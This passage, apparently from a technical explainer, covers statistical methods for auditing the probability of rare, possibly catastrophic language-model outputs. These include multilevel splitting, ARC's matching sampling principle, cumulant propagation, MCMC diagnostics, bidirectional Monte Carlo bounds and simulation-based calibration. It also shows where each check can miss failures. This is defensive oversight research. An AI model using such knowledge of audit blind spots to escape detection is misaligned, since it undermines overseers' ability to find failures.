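1. Start with 2,000 whitened activation vectors from runs on random inputs.
2. Set the next threshold so that about 40% of the vectors reach it, and multiply the running estimate by that share.
3. Discard the other vectors and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy with 900 Langevin steps, rejecting any move that would take it below the threshold.
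5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches 0.

A target with probability 10^-9 takes about 23 levels, since 0.4^23 is about 7 × 10^-10. If the vectors at each level were independent draws from the correct distribution, the typical relative error would be about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 60 billion runs for the same accuracy.

The Langevin steps require a formula for how probable each activation vector is, and nobody has one for the real activations. Parulekar and Liu instead assume a distribution, which they call the activation prior. It treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a *Student-t distribution* with 5 degrees of freedom. In its ideal form, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under this prior, but the estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased for real inputs only if the prior matches the real activations.

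The choice of prior matters most in the tails. A value above 6 has a probability of about 10^-9 under a standard normal distribution and about 9 × 10^-4 under a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Parulekar and Liu tried several priors on the two-layer model, using 12 targets for hexadecimal inputs. With a normal prior, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With Student-t priors, this share fell to 50% at 10 degrees of freedom, 8% at 5 and zero at 3, which gives the heaviest tails. It also fell to zero when they kept 5 degrees of freedom but let extreme values occur in many coordinates together. The prior mattered much less for the two other kinds of input.

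Repeating the method doesn't expose a bad prior. In every repeated setting, the median spread between runs for the same token was at most a factor of 1.26, but the errors had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten. The Markov chains also passed the usual checks, with correlations that lasted about 10 of the 900 steps. An auditor who looked only at the agreement between runs would think the estimates far more accurate than they are. Some of the vectors the sampler reaches may also not correspond to any possible text.

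### How the penalty for underestimates changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the *Itakura–Saito loss*:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the true and estimated probabilities, so the same proportional error counts equally for very rare and less rare outputs. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For a factor of a thousand, the losses are 5.9 and 992.

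Parulekar and Liu generalize this loss to

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\delta)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant δ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so the estimates don't need to be adjusted first. The loss is lowest when the estimate is correct. When δ is negligible, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally if they are off by the same factor. The table shows the average loss over all eight kinds of input.

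| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis-Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

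With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the α = 2 loss hardly penalizes overestimates. Splitting's estimates are centred closer to the truth but more scattered, and a few severe underestimates can dominate its average loss. The importance sampling methods did badly because they often returned zero.

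None of these results is accurate in absolute terms. At α = 1.5 on the one-layer model, splitting scored about the same as an estimator that was wrong by a factor of 110 on every token would. QLD's score corresponds to a factor of about 1,270. A few very large errors can raise an average, so typical estimates may be more accurate than these factors imply.

Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing α to fit the purpose, with values of 3 to 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks. But when underestimates are penalized heavily, an estimator that has learned nothing can score well. An auditor who has seen no target in 65,536 runs could answer 1/65,536 every time. At α = 2, the loss from this answer is at most 8.6 on any target in the test, so it would have beaten every method on the two-layer and four-layer models. At α = 1.5, the loss from the same answer is 243 on a target with probability 10^-9.

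The comparison has other weaknesses. The "true" probabilities are estimated from 2^32 runs, in which a token with probability 10^-9 appears only about four times, so its estimate has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long. QLD improved on its 2024 results partly because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in its published code. All these results are for small models and single output tokens, with inputs made of independent tokens, unlike real prompts.

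### The matching sampling principle

QLD and splitting both fit a distribution to recorded activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which devised the vault thought experiment, wants to calculate a model's average behaviour from its weights instead. ARC's *Competing with sampling* presents the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that such a calculation can always do at least as well as sampling.

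Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that specifies the question. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. Given θ, π, c and any tolerance ε > 0, G must meet three conditions:

1. **Time.** G takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
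2. **Error.** On average over contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr]$$

3. **Method.** G is "mechanistic".

These are the time and squared error of 1/ε² random runs, so ε = 0.001 corresponds to a million runs. The principle includes contexts because π could otherwise just contain the answer. This version requires only that a suitable π exists. A more practical version requires an algorithm that finds π by following the network's training and takes about as long as the training does.

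ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means deducing a network's average output from its structure instead of generalizing from examples. Suppose a simple structural argument suggests that the average output is 0, but a hundred random inputs all give an output of 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because the structural argument gives no reason to expect a 1 on any unchecked input. ARC suggests the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, but says this is not entirely correct.

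Plain sampling already meets the principle's time and error conditions on average, so the principle goes beyond sampling only in the requirement that uses this undefined word. Without a definition, nobody can yet prove or refute the principle in general. Researchers can still test whether a particular calculation is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

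ARC illustrates the value of understanding a model's structure with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with probability 10^-6. An auditor who understands the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get 10^-18 for a catastrophe. According to ARC, this estimate takes roughly 3 million samples instead of 10^18.

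Three million samples give the right order of magnitude at best. A million draws for one condition contain one hit on average, but 37% of the time they contain none. If any of the three conditions has no hits, which happens 75% of the time, the estimated product is 0. Reducing the product's typical relative error to 10% takes about 300 hits, and therefore 300 million draws, for each condition. Direct sampling would still need about a hundred billion times as many draws for the same accuracy.

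The estimate also depends heavily on independence. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions at once through a common cause. Each condition's own probability rises by at most 0.1%, but the probability of a catastrophe rises from 10^-18 to 10^-9. A set of 300 million draws would include such an input only about a quarter of the time, so the auditor needs an argument about the model's structure to justify independence.

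### Guessing zero on a combination lock

Squared error is a poor criterion for rare outputs. Suppose a network works as a lock that outputs 1 for one of the billion nine-digit combinations and 0 for all others. Its average output on random combinations is p = 10^-9.

- Guessing zero has a squared error of p² = 10^-18.
- A million random runs have an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/10^6, or about 10^-15.

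By this measure, guessing zero is a thousand times better than estimating from a million runs, even though the guess would be the same for a lock that never opens.

The matching sampling principle has the same weakness. With a budget equal to N runs, the error condition allows a squared error of about p/N, which is more than p² whenever N is less than 1/p. An estimator that always returns 0 therefore meets the time and error conditions at any budget below a billion runs. At a budget of a million runs, any estimate up to about 32 times the true probability also meets them. The error condition is stricter at larger budgets, requiring an error of about 3% at 10^12 runs, but plain sampling is also that accurate with 10^12 runs.

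Matching sampling in squared error is therefore no evidence that a method can detect rare failures. ARC hopes a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. For an audit, that improvement has to be in relative error, where a guess of zero is always off by 100%.

A structural calculation could succeed on the lock if the network compares each digit with a stored one, because the weights then show that exactly one combination works. But the network might instead scramble the digits with a function that is hard to reverse and has a billion possible results, and open if the result matches a stored value. Treating the scrambled result as random again gives an estimate of 10^-9, which is correct on average over locks of this kind. About 37% of these locks have no working combination, but the estimate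 for them is also 10^-9.

### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

*Cumulant propagation* is ARC's main method for calculating a network's average output without running it. *Cumulants* are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method starts with the input's cumulants and works out each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's.

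A small network illustrates the calculation. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, and its activation function is *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. **Input.** Both means are 0, both variances are 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. **First weights.** The network computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. This step is exact.
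3. **First ReLU.** The outputs h₁ and h₂ each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Their covariance is a series in powers of 0.6, whose first two terms give 0.179. The exact value is 0.180.
4. **Second weights.** The network computes y = h₁ − h₂, which has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.
5. **Second ReLU.** If y were normal, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.322, or 0.227.

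The correct average is 0.178. The estimate is 27% too high because y isn't normal; for example, y is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative. Tracking higher-order cumulants can correct such errors. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its distribution is much closer to normal and the corrections are small.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate weight matrices and activation functions as in the example. For a network of width n (n neurons in each layer), if the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. A full table of cumulants of order K has n^K entries, so greater accuracy takes more computation.

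Wu and colleagues reach this rate by separately handling cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. For odd K, they also track one summary number from the next order. Without these changes, the error stopped falling with width. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers become negligible as the network gets wider. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so cutting off the series there leaves an error that remains however wide the network is.

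### The theorem and the experiments

The paper's main theorem covers MLPs with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The input is also normally distributed. For any error level ε that doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/n, the method achieves a mean squared error on the order of ε² in time on the order of n²/ε². Sampling takes the same time, since it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. If ε² is at most on the order of 1/n², a more compact way of storing the cumulants reduces the method's time to n/ε², which makes it n times faster than sampling.

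The theorem leaves out constant factors, and its error is an average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network an auditor might have.

The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide and measured computation in arithmetic operations. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times with four. With eight layers, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the programs are often slower than sampling in actual running time, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

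For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeds 3, so that the average output is a probability. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 × 10^-6. Guessing zero would have a relative error of 100%, so this result doesn't have the weakness of the lock example. The method was more accurate than all the others they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

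Similar methods work on other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes them as alternating between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the calculation manageable. When estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula with three variables in each clause, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. This is consistent with counting solutions being hard, because the error is averaged over random formulas. The methods are further behind sampling on *permanents*, which resemble determinants without the minus signs, for random matrices of zeros and ones.

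### What is known for trained networks

Cumulant propagation has no such guarantee for trained networks, because it drops high-order cumulants and training can make particular ones important. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

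As a remedy, ARC proposes giving the calculation "advice" about which cumulants to track and updating it at every training step. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this works as stated, since a network could begin by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights. For networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights, ARC reports substantial partial progress but no complete solution.

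The clearest results for fully trained networks come from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, so it picks out the smaller one. The difference between its two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in different regions. Near the line x₀ = x₁, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the model is wrong only in a thin wedge there. The wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This estimate took a few operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

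For a model with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input, ARC's calculation only roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. A model with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers gets 95.3% of cases right, but ARC has not been able to calculate that figure as efficiently as sampling does. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons approximately compute, such as the largest number so far. But most of the others have denser connections, and the researchers could not control the errors from their approximations. ARC has published the model as an open challenge and says that matching sampling on it would be a major research breakthrough.

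## Checking an approximate answer when the truth is unknown

ARC can compare its AlgZoo estimates with measured error rates because those models are small enough to run many times. An auditor who conditions a large model on rare evidence has no such measurement to compare with. The remaining checks range from warning signs, which can reveal a failure but never rule one out, to proofs that the answer lies in a certain interval.

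### Warning signs in the draws

The usual check on a Markov chain is to run several chains and compare them. For chains of N steps, let W be the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chains' means. The statistic *R-hat* is

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{B}{W}}$$

and it is close to 1 when the chains agree. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, showed that the traditional version misses failures when a chain has heavy tails or when the chains have different variances. For example, two chains with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 10 have an R-hat near 1, although they describe different distributions. A version based on ranks fixes these cases.

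No version of R-hat can detect a region that no chain has entered. If every chain in the earlier witness example starts among honest witnesses and stays there, R-hat is about 1 although the chains have missed the hoax. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) point out in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* that R-hat also depends on which quantity the auditor monitors. If two chains are in opposite explanations, the witnesses in each chain nearly always agree with one another, so an R-hat computed from the number who agree would still be close to 1.

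The effective sample size has the same blind spot, because a chain that moves freely among honest witnesses has low correlations between successive states.

The *Pareto-k* diagnostic checks importance weights by fitting a curve to the largest ones. Under this curve, the share of weights above x falls in proportion to x^(−1/k), so doubling x leaves a quarter as many weights above it when k = 0.5 and half as many when k = 1. The variance of the weights is infinite when k is 0.5 or more, and a common rule is to distrust estimates with k above 0.7. The diagnostic detects proposals that occasionally produce an enormous weight, but it can't detect the problem in the earlier example with a million numbers, where the weights have no heavy tail until a draw hits the one number that matters.

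Agreement between different methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) mention cases where very different algorithms gave nearly the same value with high confidence and were all far from the truth. Coherence tests don't reveal a missed region either, because a sampler that never finds the hoax can give perfectly coherent answers for a world without hoaxes.

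### Bounds from both sides

Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) both give an unbiased estimate Ẑ of the probability of the evidence, Z. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \hat Z] \le \ln \mathbb{E}[\hat Z] = \ln Z$$

The average of ln Ẑ is therefore a lower bound on ln Z. A single estimate is also unlikely to be much too high, because by Markov's inequality the probability that Ẑ exceeds 20 times Z is at most 5%. But an estimate can easily be far too low, as it is when every draw misses the hoax.

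An upper bound is harder to get because it has to rule out any further probability that the sampler hasn't found. A single exact draw from the posterior makes this possible. Let w(z) = p(e | z) be the weight of a latent state z given the evidence e. Averaged over the posterior, its reciprocal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid e)}\!\left[\frac{1}{w(z)}\right] = \sum_z \frac{p(z)\,w(z)}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{w(z)} = \frac{1}{Z}$$

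The same argument about logarithms then shows that the average of ln w(z) over posterior draws is at least ln Z. If the hoax has 30% of the posterior probability, an exact draw lands on it 30% of the time, even if the sampler cannot find it.

In the alarm example, the average log-weight is −4.39 for draws from the prior and −1.83 for draws from the posterior. P(alarm) must therefore lie between 0.012 and 0.161, and the true value is 0.0338. Averaging more weights brings the bounds closer together. When the lower bound uses 1,000 prior draws and the upper bound uses 999 prior draws plus one exact posterior draw, the expected bounds are only about 0.011 nats apart. Individual runs vary by about 0.10 nats, so the auditor has to average many runs to measure a gap that small.

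*Bidirectional Monte Carlo*, which Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes such bounds useful on larger problems. It passes through intermediate distributions proportional to p(z) p(e | z)^β. A forward run starts from the prior, raises β from 0 to 1, and gives the lower bound. A reverse run starts from the exact posterior draw, lowers β from 1 to 0, and gives the upper bound. Both bounds converge to ln Z as the number of steps grows.

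In 2016, Grosse and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the bounds also limits the error of the forward run's samples, because the gap is at least the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, between the samples' distribution and the posterior. They computed both quantities on small grids. When barriers separated four peaks, the gap was 1.18 nats and the true sum was 1.09. On a grid without such barriers, the gap was 0.07 nats and the true sum was 0.005, so the bound was loose but still small.

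An auditor needs a much smaller gap between the bounds on ln Z than a statistician comparing models does. For model comparison, Grosse and colleagues treat ln Z as settled when the bounds are within 1 nat of each other. But the total variation distance is only guaranteed to be at most (√J)/2, where J is the sum of the two divergences. A gap of 1 nat therefore allows an error of up to 0.5 in the answer to a query, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes a gap of 0.0004 nats.

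Zhao and colleagues extended the method to language models with SMC. To get the upper bound, they include the exact text among the K particles and keep at least one copy of it at every resampling step. The gap between the upper and lower bounds then limits the error of a text drawn from the final particles, and this gap shrinks as K grows. They used these bounds to measure the divergences in their comparison of twists, but only on a 33-million-parameter model and GPT-2 Medium.

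### Evidence that the auditor supplies

Simulating the latent variables z and the evidence e together gives an exact posterior draw. Because p(z) p(e | z) = p(e) p(z | e), drawing z and then e produces pairs with the same distribution as drawing e first and then z from its posterior. If a simulated plant has a broken sensor and its alarm sounds, the sensor's broken state is an exact posterior draw given the alarm. Zhao and colleagues used this fact to get exact samples for infilling.

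The method fails when the auditor chooses improbable evidence, because an exact draw then requires rejection sampling, which is too slow. In 2015, Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data.

The guarantee no longer holds if the exact draw is replaced with an approximate one. Suppose the posterior probability of a hoax is 0.9, the sampler gives it 0.5, and the supposedly exact draws come from a source that gives it 0.1. In Grosse and colleagues' version of this example, the measured gap averages −0.88 nats, although the true sum of divergences is +0.88. A negative gap at least shows that something is wrong, but a less extreme mistake could make the gap zero.

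For real data, they propose fitting the model's general settings to the data, simulating similar data, and measuring the gap on the simulation. The user then runs the forward method on both datasets and checks that the lower bounds level off at similar rates. In their test on a regression with health data, the two curves behaved alike. They call the comparison heuristic and would have preferred a stronger test. The curves can also look alike if both forward runs miss the same kind of region, although the exact draws should reveal this problem on the simulated data.

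### Simulation-based calibration

*Simulation-based calibration* uses the same paired draws to test any method that produces posterior samples. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give this procedure:

1. Draw a latent value z from the prior.
2. Simulate evidence e from z.
3. Use the method to draw L posterior samples given e.
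4. Count how many samples are smaller than z. This count is the *rank* of z.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the method is exact and its samples are independent, then z and the L samples are all draws from the same posterior, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. Posteriors that are too narrow give too many extreme ranks, posteriors that are too wide give too many middle ones, and a biased method tilts the histogram to one side. Yes/no variables, such as a valve fault, produce ties between z and the samples, which Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) break at random in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*.

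They also explain how a useless method can pass this check. Suppose a program ignores the alarm and always samples the faults from the prior. The simulated faults also come from the prior, so their ranks are uniform. The remedy is to rank a quantity that also depends on the evidence, such as the probability of the observed alarm signal given the faults. When the alarm sounds, this probability is higher for the actual faults than for a draw from the prior 84% of the time (counting ties as half), instead of the 50% expected from a correct method. But the alarm is usually silent, so the figure over all simulations is only 52%. With one sample per simulation, it takes about 2,000 simulations to distinguish this from 50%.

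This dilution is the main obstacle to certifying a single query. Calibration here is averaged over the evidence the model tends to produce, a limitation that *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes as general to Bayesian inference. If the auditor's evidence has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 simulations have a 0.1% chance of including it. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) add in *Posterior SBC* that even unlimited simulations are not enough, because opposite biases for different evidence can cancel in the histogram.

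A proposed version of the test concentrates on the actual evidence e. It draws z from the approximate posterior given e, simulates further evidence e′ from z, and ranks z among new samples given both e and e′. In one test on a model of 50 related groups with five observations each, the ordinary version found no problem even with many simulations, while the new version detected a bias for the data at hand.

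The new version normally gets its first draws from the method under test. Säilynoja and colleagues think a biased method is very unlikely to stay consistent as evidence is added, but a method that has lost an explanation can do so. A sampler that only draws explanations in which the witnesses are honest can be exact for a different prior, one that gives hoaxes zero probability. It then simulates further evidence from honest witnesses, updates correctly under that prior, and passes. The ordinary test could expose this sampler if its simulations include enough hoaxes.

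### Guaranteed bounds for programs

For some probabilistic programs, a computer can prove that the answer lies within an interval without simulating anything. In *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) replace each random number with a set of intervals and carry out the program's arithmetic on whole intervals.

The earlier coin, with a flat prior on its bias and one toss that landed heads, shows how this works. If we split the possible biases into ten equal intervals, each has prior probability 0.1. In the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of heads is between 0.5 and 0.6, so the interval contributes between 0.05 and 0.06 to the total. Biases above 0.5 contribute between 0.35 and 0.40, and those below 0.5 between 0.10 and 0.15. The posterior probability of a bias above 0.5 must therefore lie between 0.35/(0.35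 + 0.15) = 0.70 and 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. With 100 intervals, the range is 0.745 to 0.755, and the exact answer is 0.75.

Beutner and colleagues' tool, GuBPI, also handles programs with unbounded loops. In their hardest example, a lost pedestrian walks back and forth at random until reaching home, and the task is to infer where the walk began from its approximate total length. Two standard methods, one of them Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds, which proved that the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples were wrong. Simulation-based calibration ran for 32 hours on the same example without a clear result.

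The benchmark programs were small, and most queries took between a fraction of a second and two minutes. But moving from one dimension to two in a model with two peaks raised the time from 39 seconds to 4 hours. The work grows exponentially with the number of random choices. Dividing each of 20 choices into 100 intervals, for example, gives 10^40 combinations. Programs with many branches also have too many paths to follow. The guarantee also assumes that the code is correct. On several queries, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier bounding tool, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

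An auditor can get similar bounds for a language model by stopping an enumeration early, as with the alarm table, but if the evidence is rare, the list must be almost complete. If the evidence has probability 0.001, the auditor can leave no more than about 0.00001 of the total probability unexplored to narrow a conditional answer to a range 0.01 wide.

### From small models to large ones

When none of these methods gives a bound for the query, auditors can fall back on results from smaller models:

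1. On models small enough to enumerate, the method's answers are accurate.
2. The method's error does not grow with the size of the model.
3. Its answers on large models are therefore accurate too.

The first premise is often true and easy to check, as it was for GFlowNets on small causal graphs. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, but Grosse and colleagues caution that tests on small problems may not reflect performance on hard ones. Talts and colleagues note that models with known answers usually differ in structure from the models people want to use.

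Small cases can mislead an auditor about how fast the error grows with length. Suppose the earlier proposal, with a mismatch of 0.1 nats per token, is used to estimate the probability of the evidence from 10,000 weighted draws. The typical relative error is 0.4% for one token and 0.7% for two, the longest case that can be enumerated with GPT-2's vocabulary. The error reaches 14% at 30 tokens, and at 300 tokens a typical run's estimate is less than 1% of the true probability.

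The theory supports the second premise only under conditions that nobody can check in a large model. For SMC, the errors in the twist functions must shrink as texts get longer, and the theorem on cumulant propagation covers only random weights. On the trained AlgoZoo models, ARC's calculations lost their advantage over sampling as the models grew, which is evidence against the premise.

Bidirectional bounds could test the premise directly, because they work at lengths far too long to enumerate. An auditor could measure the gap at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens and see whether it grows. Zhao and colleagues don't answer this, because they used their two models for different tasks. Even a flat trend would apply only to evidence that the model generates itself. A larger model may also have explanations that a smaller one lacks, such as a hoax that only the larger model can represent, and a trend can't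 reveal a kind of error that hasn't appeared yet.

### An audit report for one query

Suppose a language model generates a maintenance log that ends with a particular ten-token alarm message, and an auditor wants to know the probability that the model wrote near the start that a valve was faulty. The auditor runs SMC 20 times with 1,000 particles and gets an average estimate of 0.35. The auditor also generates logs from the model and keeps 200 that end in some alarm message. Because these logs are selected only by their endings, the beginning of each is an exact posterior draw given its ending. The report could then read as follows, with invented numbers.

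| Possible error | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of the message is far too high | Unbiased estimate of 10^-8 from one run | Bounded: at least 5 × 10^-10 with 95% confidence |
| SMC is biased on messages the model generates | Average gap of 0.04 nats on the 200 logs | Bounded on average: at most 0.10, apart from noise in the gap |
| The answer varies between runs | Standard error of 0.01 over 20 runs | Tested |
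| The posteriors are too narrow or too wide | Uniform ranks in 1,000 simulations | Tested on average |
| The chosen message is harder than the generated ones | Lower bounds level off at similar rates | Tested weakly, otherwise assumed away |
| Every run misses the same explanation of this message | None, since agreement between runs can't show it | Assumed away |
| The model's text probabilities differ from its beliefs about valves | None | Assumed away |

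The standard error of 0.01 covers only the third row, though it is the figure an auditor would be most tempted to print next to 0.35. The bound of 0.10 applies to an average over other messages. For the message in the query, the guaranteed range is still practically 0 to 1.

The auditor could get a real bound on the error by asking about logs that end in any alarm message, not just this one, though this is a broader question. If 3% of generated logs end in an alarm message, rejection sampling with about 615,000 logs gives an answer within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence. The table's rows about sampling then no longer apply, but the last row still does.
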